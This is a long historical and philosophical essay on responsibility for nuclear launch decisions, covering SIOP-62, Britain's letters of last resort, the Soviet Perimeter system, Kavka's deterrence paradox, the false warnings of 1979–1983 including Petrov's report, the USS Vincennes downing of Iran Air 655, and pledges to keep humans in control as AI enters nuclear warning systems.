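Pre-delegation concerned who could give the order. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) set out the strikes, combining the nuclear plans of all the American commands. Its first version, SIOP-62, took effect on 15 April 1961. That September, Kennedy received a briefing on it, whose text survives in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

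Planners in Omaha began with more than 80,000 potential targets, cut them to 3,729 installations and grouped these around 1,060 aiming points. The plan's 14 options differed in how long the forces had had to prepare. Option 1 would have launched whatever was on alert, 1,004 aircraft and missiles carrying 1,685 weapons. Option 7, after six hours of preparation, had 1,658 aircraft and missiles ready. Option 14, after at least 14 hours, used 2,244, carrying 3,267 weapons. The smallest attack was therefore also the earliest, and a president who waited for a clearer picture would have had a larger one.

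The president could order the plan as retaliation for a Soviet nuclear strike or as a pre-emptive attack. The Joint Chiefs would set the hour of alert based on intelligence, commanders' recommendations or commanders' declarations of emergency. They would set the hour of execution only after the president had authorised it. The president could spare targets in any or all of the Soviet Union's satellite states, except their air defences. He could also forbid direct attacks on cities or another category of target, although the plan was not designed for that.

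The briefer warned Kennedy that leaving out any part of the attack carried "grave risks". The bombers were to "bomb as you go". The first weapons would destroy the outer defences, and later aircraft would fly in through the gaps. If the president spared some of the early targets, the crews behind them might fly into working defences. The plan was "designed for execution as a whole", and there was no effective way to rework it quickly once the order had gone out. The argument was sound given how planners had built the attack, but it meant that decisions about bomber routes now limited the president's choice.

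A requirement that Eisenhower approved in February 1960 had a similar effect. He accepted the principle of attacking military and urban-industrial targets together, with at least a 75 percent chance of delivering a weapon to each. Planners then added weapons to a target until they reached the probability they wanted. For example, if each weapon had an even chance of getting through, two weapons would give a 75 percent chance that at least one arrived, three would give 87.5 percent, and four about 94 percent. Raising the requirement from 75 to 90 percent would therefore double the number of weapons from two to four, all of which could explode on the target.

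Under SIOP-62, according to the National Security Archive, a Russian city the size of Nagasaki would have received three 80-kiloton weapons. The Nagasaki bomb was about 20 kilotons. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) reports a June 1961 Joint Chiefs estimate that the full plan would kill about half the Soviet population, not counting deaths elsewhere. Eisenhower reportedly said later that the plan frightened the devil out of him, but he had approved the principle behind it. McNamara, top commanders and White House scientists also disliked the plan, but the National Security Archive (2007) notes that McNamara's first revision was still massively destructive.

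Under SIOP-62, planners had largely determined what an attack would be, leaving the president to decide whether to launch it. Dennis Thompson's answer to officials who plead that they had no choice applies in part to Kennedy, who had not selected the options but could still refuse them all or demand better ones in peacetime. During an attack, refusal would have been almost his only real alternative. A commander acting under pre-delegated authority would have been in a worse position, since no smaller plan for a strike on the Soviet Union appears in the known record. The exact connection between the pre-delegation orders and SIOP-62 remains unclear.

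### Letters of last resort

A new British prime minister writes orders for the same emergency alone and by hand, in identical letters to the commanders of the Royal Navy's four nuclear missile submarines. Each letter goes into a safe on board, and at least one of the submarines is always on patrol. The government keeps the details secret, and much of what the public knows comes from Peter Hennessy, a historian who interviewed former ministers and officials for *The Secret State* and for BBC radio.

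The orders apply if an attack has destroyed the government and killed the prime minister along with the deputies named to decide in his or her place. To determine whether this has happened, the commander reportedly runs a series of checks after naval signals stop, including whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Silence is treated as evidence of an attack, as it was for Eisenhower's Atlantic commander. A broken aerial can also cause silence, but a hidden submarine can keep listening for days, while a bomber base that expects missiles cannot.

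The commander then opens the safe. Hennessy and press reports describe four possible instructions: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or place the submarine under an ally's command, usually said to be the United States or Australia. The crew reportedly needs no code from ashore to launch the missiles; if it did, a letter ordering retaliation would be useless. Several crew members must still act together to fire one.

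A prime minister who writes "retaliate" decides without knowing who attacked, whether the war is already over, or how many people in Britain are still alive and depend on the war ending. The commander will know a little more, though perhaps not much from a submarine in the Atlantic. If the letter says "use your own judgment", the prime minister has left the decision to an unelected naval officer.

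When prime ministers leave office, officials destroy the letters unopened. Most prime ministers have not said what they wrote. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, told Hennessy that he would have used the weapons if necessary, but that if he had lived, he could never have forgiven himself. In July 2016 Theresa May told Parliament that she would be prepared to authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, but nobody can compare that answer with her letter. The prime minister alone decides what the letter orders, and destroying it removes the direct evidence of what he or she intended.

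### Perimeter

The Soviet Union prepared for the death of its leaders with a system called Perimeter, which went on duty in the mid-1980s. The most detailed public accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it, and the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Dead Hand* (2009). They say the system stayed mostly dormant until senior leaders switched it on in a crisis. Two further conditions then had to be met: sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, from signs such as shaking, radiation and changes in air pressure, and the links to the General Staff had to be cut.

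If all these conditions held, authority passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. The crew then had to launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles. Those missiles would have fired without any action by their own crews. Machines gathered the evidence and carried out the order, but a few officers in the bunker decided whether to give it.

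Accounts conflict on whether sensors alone could trigger a launch by Perimeter. Some former Soviet officials told American interviewers in the early 1990s about a version that worked this way. Others said designers had proposed such a system but the military leadership rejected it. Lewis and Tertrais agree with the second group. They write that the fully automatic "Dead Hand" was a concept that nobody implemented, and that Perimeter "must be switched on and a person remains in the decision-making loop." Yarynich's inside knowledge makes this the more credible version, but the Russian government has released no technical record that would settle it. It is also unclear how the present system works, although the head of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty.

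Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely because a leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, rather than launch at once for fear of losing the chance. If the warning was real, somebody would still be able to retaliate. This argument is serious because the usual danger is a decision made in minutes on bad information. But it depends on the duty crew. Yarynich told Hoffman that an officer in the bunker might refuse to launch because destroying the rest of the world would make no sense, and that he himself would not have launched.

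The crew would have known little more than that their screens indicated explosions and Moscow did not answer. They had not chosen the policy or set the sensor thresholds, and they could not go outside to look. Whoever switched the system on would have decided that retaliation should remain possible. The crew would have made the actual decision to kill, based on evidence a machine had selected, and each officer could have told himself that the leadership had already made it.

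### Kavka's paradox

It is hard to see how anyone could have been right to prepare any of these orders if Yarynich was correct that a retaliatory launch would have been senseless. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978) that it can be right to intend a retaliation that would be wrong to carry out.

He describes a leader who faces a vast and unjust attack. The leader correctly believes that only a real intention to retaliate is likely to prevent it, that this intention will very probably succeed, and that the retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less. If the attack came anyway, there would be conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, because retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and save nobody.

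Let *p* be the chance of attack if the leader has no intention to retaliate, *q* the chance if he has one, *A* the deaths from the attack and *R* the deaths from the retaliation. Intending to retaliate reduces the expected number of deaths if

*q*(*A* + *R*) < *pA*

Suppose that each side's strike would kill 50 million people and that the intention to retaliate cuts the chance of attack from 20 percent to 2 percent. The intention then lowers the expected death toll on both sides from 10 million to 2 million. But once an attack has happened, 50 million people are dead whatever the leader does, and retaliating would kill another 50 million.

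Kavka's conclusion contradicts a principle that most people accept, that it is wrong to intend what one knows it would be wrong to do. He thinks the principle holds in ordinary cases because the main effect of an intention is usually the act it leads to. A burglar's plan is bad mainly because it leads to a burglary. A deterrent intention also has what Kavka calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anyone carries it out. These effects make the terrible act less likely.

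Kavka argued that a rational and morally good leader who knows that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it, because he knows he would not go through with it. If forming that intention is the right thing to do, the leader might have to make himself a worse person in order to do it. Kavka later illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a mildly poisonous liquid the next afternoon. Because the billionaire pays in the morning, there is no reason left to drink by the afternoon, and a person who foresees this at midnight cannot form the intention.

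John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez rejected the argument in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987). In their view, a person who resolves to kill innocents if a condition arises has already made a murderous choice, even if the condition never arises. This will not persuade someone who thinks only consequences matter morally. Many people are less sure of that, and would think worse of a neighbour who had sincerely resolved to kill a burglar's children, even if the resolution kept burglars away.

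David Gauthier's *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984) argues that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is rational to carry it out when deterrence fails, because the consequences of failure were part of the policy from the start. This claim concerns rationality, so it does not show that the killing would be morally right. It is also hard to accept at the moment of decision, when the policy can no longer bring any benefit and carrying it out would only cause deaths.

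Deterrence may also not require an intention to retaliate. A leader could bluff, or could rely on an enemy's unwillingness to gamble on what the owner of a large arsenal might do. The philosopher David Lewis thought that the existence of the weapons is enough to deter, and that Kavka's case therefore has little to do with the real world. This seems right about much of nuclear deterrence. The letters of last resort make bluffing easy, because a prime minister can threaten retaliation in public and write "do not retaliate" in private. But the bluff depends on a crew who are sincerely ready to fire, so a leader who avoids forming the intention still relies on other people to have it.

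### The author's blame and the executor's

Kavka's leader must both form the intention to retaliate and later act on it. A written order splits these roles between two people, which removes much of the psychological difficulty. A prime minister who could never bring herself to fire after an attack can still write "retaliate" beforehand and leave the rest to an officer whose training makes hesitation unlikely. If deterrence requires somebody to become a worse person, it need not be the person who writes the order. The Air Force's treatment of Major Hering fits this pattern, since it removed him as a launch officer for asking the kind of question that might make a person hesitate.

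The justification for writing a nuclear order in advance does not extend to the person who carries it out. If Kavka is correct, writing the order was right because it would probably prevent an attack. By the time a submarine commander opens the safe containing the order, the attack has happened and can no longer be prevented. The commander knows this, as the order's writer could not, and on Kavka's assumptions it makes firing wrong. "I had my orders" is then a weaker defence for the commander than for a missile crew in a bunker, who cannot tell whether deterrence has failed or their own president is starting the war.

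This criticism does not apply to every advance order. An air-defence commander who fired a nuclear warhead at incoming bombers would still have been saving lives, and a strike on missiles that an enemy had not yet launched might also save lives. SIOP-62 made it hard to strike such targets without also striking cities, and the people who designed it that way share the blame for the strikes on cities that a president could not easily leave out.

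Whether the letter's author did something wrong depends largely on whether Kavka is right. If he is wrong, a prime minister who sincerely ordered retaliation against a city did wrong on the day she wrote the letter, even though it was later shredded unopened. If he is right, she did nothing wrong in writing it, although she would still be causally responsible for the deaths if the commander obeyed. If the commander were also excused because the navy had trained him to obey, nobody would be to blame for millions of deaths, and careful people would have arranged this responsibility void in advance.

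Kavka's defence also applies only to intentions that an enemy can learn of or guess. Eisenhower restricted his instructions to a few readers, and the Soviet government concealed Perimeter from the country it was meant to deter. The enemy could still assume that such arrangements existed, so secrecy did not remove the deterrent effect entirely. But a particular clause that no enemy knew about could not deter anyone, so its author would have to defend it by what it would make people do.

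## False warnings of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983

A president who launches on warning, before any missile has landed, has to rely on what satellites, radars and computers report in the first few minutes. There is no time to wait for the proof that Eisenhower demanded of his commanders or for the explosions that Perimeter's sensors were built to detect. Between 1979 and 1983, American and Soviet systems both reported attacks that were not taking place.

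### The time available

The United States could not launch on warning until the early 1970s, when it acquired its warning satellites. Bruce Blair's *Loose cannons* (2020) gives the timeline for an attack by Russian land-based missiles.

| Minutes after enemy launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missiles |
| 4 | Warning teams must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
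| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order |
| 18–22 | The order goes out and crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first enemy warheads land |

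On this schedule, the president would have to give the order by about minute 17, when the last missiles would leave their silos just as the first warheads arrived. If the warheads took the full thirty minutes, the president would have about three more minutes. A president who waited for the radars would have between two and seven minutes left to think. Submarine-launched missiles could halve the flight time.

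Blair argues that the schedule turns people into "virtual automatons". He quotes General Lee Butler, who once led the strategic forces, as saying the system drove the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". The officers on duty during the alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not behave like automatons, but those alarms tested only the first few minutes of such a schedule.

### What each conference decided

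Four American command posts shared the warning data: the North American air-defence command (NORAD), Strategic Air Command in Omaha, the Pentagon's command center, and an alternate in Maryland. When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, their officers held a conference call. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes three levels of conference call.

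In a missile display conference, duty officers examined the data until NORAD's commander judged whether the data indicated a threat to North America. If he thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. They determined the nature of the threat and ordered first steps to help the forces survive. A missile attack conference added the president, but none had been convened by October 1980.

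At the lowest level, officers held 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about possible threats to North America, or roughly one possible threat every five days. They held 69 more about possible threats in the first half of 1980. Only four events over those eighteen months led to a threat assessment conference.

On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, was on the call about the warning. Odom told Brzezinski the same day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a more urgent call that included Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman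 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered it but held back because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "chilling" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

An example with invented numbers shows why the second radar mattered so much. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is one in a million, and a sensor detects every attack but also gives a false alarm one night in a thousand. Over a million nights, it will sound about 1,001 alarms, of which one is real. Now add a second, independent sensor with the same error rates. Both will give a false alarm on the same night about once in a million nights, so when both sound, the odds of an attack are about even. In a crisis, an attack may be a thousand times more likely, and an alarm from one sensor is then enough to make the odds about even.

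The calculation is valid only if the two sensors fail independently. If the same broken part produced both numbers on a screen, they count as one piece of evidence.

### Exercise data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack. According to the U.S. Space Force's *721st MSG*, engineers had planned to test new software by simulating a world war on an offline backup system. But the simulated missiles appeared on the live displays, and NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) disputes this, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

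Harold Brown, the defense secretary, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum included in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers in Omaha and at the Pentagon had noticed that other sensors contradicted NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The radars that should have been tracking the missiles were working normally but had detected none. Nor had the satellites, which sent data directly to the command posts as well as to NORAD. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which rejected the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own all-clear at eight minutes.

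By then ten fighters had taken off, along with the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown was writing within two weeks of the event and could consult the people involved, though he also had a reason to reassure the president. His account is probably more accurate, and the detail about the bombers may come from the following June, when crews did board their planes.

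Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the episode was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was most worried by press reports that nobody had told the top American leaders about it. Robert Gates, a former White House official, later wrote that Odom had woken Brzezinski at three in the morning and that Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter when the all-clear came. Historians have since questioned this account.

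Blair says that in the two scariest false alarms, which he does not date, the warning crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the required three, and their superiors "fired [them] on the spot" for the delay. Brown, by contrast, told Carter that people at every level had acted responsibly, and I know of no official review that mentions a dismissal.

Brown also assured Carter that he had ruled out a recurrence, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two more cases the next March in which test data went out as real. In one, an operator in Australia had put a switch in the wrong position. Neither did any harm, because the testers were on the line with the users and generals were watching.

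### A faulty component

The false alarms of June 1980 began with a message that NORAD sent continuously to other command posts to show that the communication lines were working. It had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A faulty circuit, reportedly a 46-cent chip, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the screen at Strategic Air Command in Omaha showed two submarine-launched missiles. According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the number quickly jumped to 200. Officers in Omaha called NORAD, whose staff saw nothing unusual because their own screen received its data by another route. They could not see what their computer was sending to everyone else. Within two minutes, Strategic Air Command's bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines.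 Six minutes after the first alarm, the Omaha screen showed 2,020 missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen, which had been clear, showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

Hart and Goldwater found that every command post rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the screens at different posts showed different attacks. The reports of land-based and submarine missiles came through the same circuit, so they were not separate evidence.

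The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But under the procedure, such a conference also triggered other steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The response to the computer's error therefore continued after people had corrected it.

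Three days later, NORAD's attempt to reproduce the fault succeeded, and the bomber crews started their engines again. The alert lasted 17 minutes.

The senators concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. They considered starting the bombers' engines a sensible precaution, because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape and many further steps separate a running engine from an attack. They also asked whether the controllers could have recognised a real attack that began amid the stray data. Brown similarly feared that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the officials were too pleased with their safeguards. The same errors during a crisis or a Soviet missile test might have frightened officers into doing more.

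GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) called the November 1979 and June 1980 failures preventable and attributed them to procedural errors and a lack of software checks on outgoing warnings. The congressional auditors blamed delays in the wider computer project on its division among eight contractors and four Air Force offices, and on a 1970 decision by the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs to make NORAD use standard computers that did not meet its needs. They did not blame the false alarms on either. Neither the auditors nor the senators singled out a person who should have noticed that the messages used to test the communication lines looked the same as attack warnings.

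NORAD changed the format of the line check and added a display of its outgoing messages. The duty officer in Omaha had been instructed to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first. False warnings continued, as GAO testified in 1985, but they had fewer ways to spread.

### Stanislav Petrov's report

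Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command center south of Moscow that received data from Soviet warning satellites. The satellite system had entered service only the year before. It reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the information as highly reliable.

Most of what the public knows about that night comes from Petrov, who described it years later to the journalist David Hoffman and others. He had no missiles to launch, and his instructions, which he had helped to write, required him to evaluate the warning and report to his superiors. Within about five minutes he told them it was a false alarm, although he had no proof and later put the odds at about even.

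Stanislav Petrov gave several reasons for judging the 1983 warning false. He had learned to expect a massive American attack, so five missiles made no sense to him as the start of a war. He also considered the satellite warning system unfinished and did not trust it. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence because they could detect missiles only several minutes after the satellites did. The five missile reports were little stronger as evidence than one, since they all came from the same system. Investigators later traced them to sunlight reflected from high clouds.

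Even if a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely, Petrov's decision to report a false alarm was easier to justify than confirming an attack. If he was wrong, radar would probably detect the missiles within minutes, though the warning would be delayed. Frightened leaders might act on a mistaken confirmation before radar could show that there was no attack. This reasoning assumes that the radars worked and that his superiors would heed their readings.

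Petrov's commanders first praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to fill in the duty log during the alarm. He replied that he had been holding a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other. He received no reward, moved to a less sensitive post and soon left the army. He believed that honouring him would have embarrassed the people who built the system. He received international awards decades later, after his former commander made the story public.

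Petrov's superiors shared responsibility for the response to the 1983 false alarm. By Petrov's own account, the reports came so quickly that an alert had already gone automatically to the General Staff, so his superiors could question his judgment, and they chose to accept it. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a launch decision could never have rested on a single source of data. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, also doubts that the Soviet leadership would have launched on a satellite warning alone. The popular version gives Petrov all the credit. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, says that "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped a retaliatory launch.

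A government has an interest in saying that its weapons were always safe, and nobody can know what would have happened with a more obedient officer on duty. The leaders Petrov reported to were also unusually afraid. The American intelligence review that The World describes found that they believed the United States might be seeking the ability to strike first. Petrov certainly kept a false warning from going up the chain of command with a duty officer's confirmation. Whether he prevented a war depends on what several other people would have done, and the evidence suggests that at least some of them would have waited for radar confirmation.

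### Credit for something that did not happen

The American officers of 1979 and 1980 used judgment, but their procedure let them compare NORAD's warning with data that reached them by another path, which engineers had set up years earlier. Petrov had to contradict the only system that could have detected an attack by that point. The case of the American officer who declined to raise the alarm in October 1979 falls somewhere in between. He departed from what his rules technically required, but did so because a second radar that should have detected an attack had not.

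Credit for avoiding a war is hard to divide for much the same reasons as blame for a death. Dennis Thompson's answer to "someone else would have done it" applies to both. Petrov still deserves credit for his part even if his superiors would have stopped a launch anyway, just as the major who approved the strike on the baker would still be to blame even if someone else had been willing to approve it. Thompson's advice to describe the outcome narrowly also helps divide the credit. Petrov can take most of the credit for his report, but credit for the peace must be shared with generals, radar crews and whoever decided that one sensor was not enough.

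An inquiry into an averted war differs from an inquiry into a death, however, because it begins with a guess about what would otherwise have happened. The greater the disaster assumed, the more credit goes to the person thought to have prevented it. Petrov is famous partly because his story can be told with a single name. The engineers who gave Omaha its own line from the satellites may have prevented as much, but they did it as routine work and their names are not known.

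Crediting people for how they decided is safer than crediting them for the outcome. If the five missiles had been real, Petrov's reasons for reporting a false alarm would have been just as good, but anyone who remembered him would remember him as the officer who missed the attack.

### Promises about the final decision

Governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons as artificial intelligence enters military systems. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. The statement is a political commitment with no means of verification.

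The following month, Congress included a statement of policy in the annual defence act that artificial intelligence should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications, which urged nuclear-armed states to keep such systems under human control and oversight. Roughly 115 states voted for it, more than forty abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

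All of this would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but no machine was about to do that in 1979, 1980 or 1983. If Carter had believed the 2s on the screen and ordered a retaliatory strike, a human would have made the decision and human crews would have carried it out by positive action. That would have satisfied both the Lima formula and the passage in the American statute about carrying out the president's decisions.

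The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* went further, promising a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". The word "informing" means the promise covers warnings as well as decisions, but the review does not specify what that human must be able to see. In June 1980, NORAD had people at every stage, but they could not see the messages their computer was sending.

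The same problem affects the president's response options. In Blair's schedule, computers predict where the warheads will land, and an officer has one minute to tell the president what each response would do, including how many civilians it would kill. Software that ranked the responses, or left one out, could largely determine the decision even though the president would still formally make it.

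More capable software might reduce false alarms, for instance by recognising sunlight on clouds. It might also merge satellite and radar data into a single confidence score. Officers could read the score more quickly, but they would lose the comparison that showed the 1979 and 1980 warnings were false. A rule for this part of the system would have to specify which sensors must agree, what separate routes their reports must take, and whether the duty officer can see those reports before the software combines them. Hart and Goldwater made a related recommendation that the officers who decide whether the country is under attack remain separate from those who respond to it.

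## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

Between 1979 and 1983, officers had several minutes to reject a false warning before a political leader would have had to act on it. An air-defence crew, by contrast, can fire on its own authority under rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may use their weapons. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had the airliner's correct altitude, but the crew got it wrong. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot software had classified the friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and in the Tornado's case the battery's crew accepted the classification.

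### The rules in the Gulf

American warships had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake and killed 37 sailors. Commanders then revised the rules of engagement to make clear that a captain did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report on the inquiry he led and his superiors' comments. It quotes many of the rules. A ship had to identify an aircraft positively before declaring it hostile and firing, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. If a potentially hostile aircraft kept closing after a warning and the captain judged an attack imminent, he had a right and a duty to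 defend his ship. A local order told crews to label every track that began in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Another passage warned that a suicide attacker would probably appear to behave normally until the attack.

Under the combined rules, an Iranian airliner had few ways to show that it was not a threat. It was labelled hostile on take-off, and flying normally could not remove all suspicion. The pilot could answer a warning or turn away, but only if he heard the warning and realised it was meant for him.

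The Vincennes's captain, Will Rogers, also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to the joint civilian and military airport at Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the Fourth of July weekend.

### Seven minutes

On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery went after them and opened fire at 10:13 local time. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters, which the rules allowed only in pursuit of an attacker that still posed an imminent threat. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had applied the rules correctly. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, argued publicly the next year that Rogers had been too aggressive.

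Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The cruiser's Aegis combat system, which connects its radar, computers and weapons, recorded the flight and most of the buttons operators pressed, so Fogarty could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered. Ranges below are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
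| 10:17 | 47 miles away, 900 feet | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:18–10:19 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet and climbing | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable, and the ship sends its first warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a possible F-14, and another operator puts that label on the large screen |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away, and he agrees but orders a warning first |
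| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire and has a fire-control radar pointed at the aircraft |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Warnings continue, and an operator begins to report a descent |
| 10:24:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves the ship |
| 10:24:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The missile hits |

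At 10:21 an officer in the Vincennes's control room jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. On the Sides, 18 miles away, two sailors had already concluded that it was a regular passenger flight, although the officer they remembered telling did not recall this. Carlson separately judged it no threat to his ship, noted it was at 11,000 feet, and turned his attention to another aircraft. His decision was easier because the airliner was not flying towards him.

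### How an airliner became an F-14

Warships and air traffic controllers use a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a radio query to an aircraft's transponder and reads the code it returns. Civilian and military aircraft both answer in Mode III, but airliners have no equipment for Mode II. Flight 655 sent the Mode III code 6760 throughout its flight. The identification supervisor on the Vincennes nevertheless saw a Mode II code, 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

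He had probably picked up a reply from a different aircraft. When he selected the track near Bandar Abbas, his equipment began listening for replies from that area. It would not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand, and he left it there for almost 90 seconds. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so a reply from a military aircraft on the runway could have reached the ship. The Aegis computer attached a code to a track only when the two matched, and it never recorded a Mode II code for Flight 655.

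After the supervisor's report, an operator typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screen in front of the senior officers. The screen showed the aircraft's position correctly, but the label was a human guess that looked as official as the measurements around it.

The F-14 label also affected the warnings. The crew sent five on a military distress frequency, although the task force's briefing said commercial aircraft would not answer there. They sent three more on the international distress frequency, followed by one from the Sides. The Vincennes's warnings gave a course and speed but no transponder code, which would have been the easiest way for the pilot to recognise his own aircraft. Fogarty found that warnings of this kind did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing. Pointing the fire-control radar at the airliner was another recognised warning, but airliners normally carry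 nothing that can detect it.

Iran had received a notice telling pilots to monitor the distress frequencies, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the airliner's failure to respond negligent. But the investigators never had the flight recorder, so they could not know what the pilots heard. Most of the warnings went out on a channel the airliner was not expected to hear, so its silence was weak evidence of hostile intent.

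### The reported descent

Rogers's large screen could not show altitude as it changed, so operators had to read it from a small display on their own consoles. In the last minute or so, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. He repeated this in every gap on the internal voice circuit because he feared that the gun battle would make the officers forget about the aircraft. By the end he was reportedly yelling.

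Nobody established why he said this. He may have misread the falling range as the altitude, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to a story he already believes. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and an attacking aircraft might well dive.

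Three other crew members supported his account, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached it independently. If they had heard it on the same circuit, their agreement confirmed no more than the second and third missile counts that came through NORAD's faulty chip in 1980. One sailor also remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which Fogarty matched to the recording of the airliner falling towards the sea half a minute after the missile struck. The ship's report that day had placed the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending before the shot. After Fogarty's report appeared, the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that Crowe had then told the public the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its air corridor.

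### The captain's decision

Rogers had about three minutes and forty seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats, which he thought more dangerous. One of his two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks.

For the Gulf deployment he had put an experienced officer beside him to summarise the air picture, and he relied on that adviser instead of reading the displays himself. This left a less experienced officer at the ship's usual air-warfare station. The recordings show that, in the last minute before launch, this less experienced officer repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons while trying to assign a weapon.

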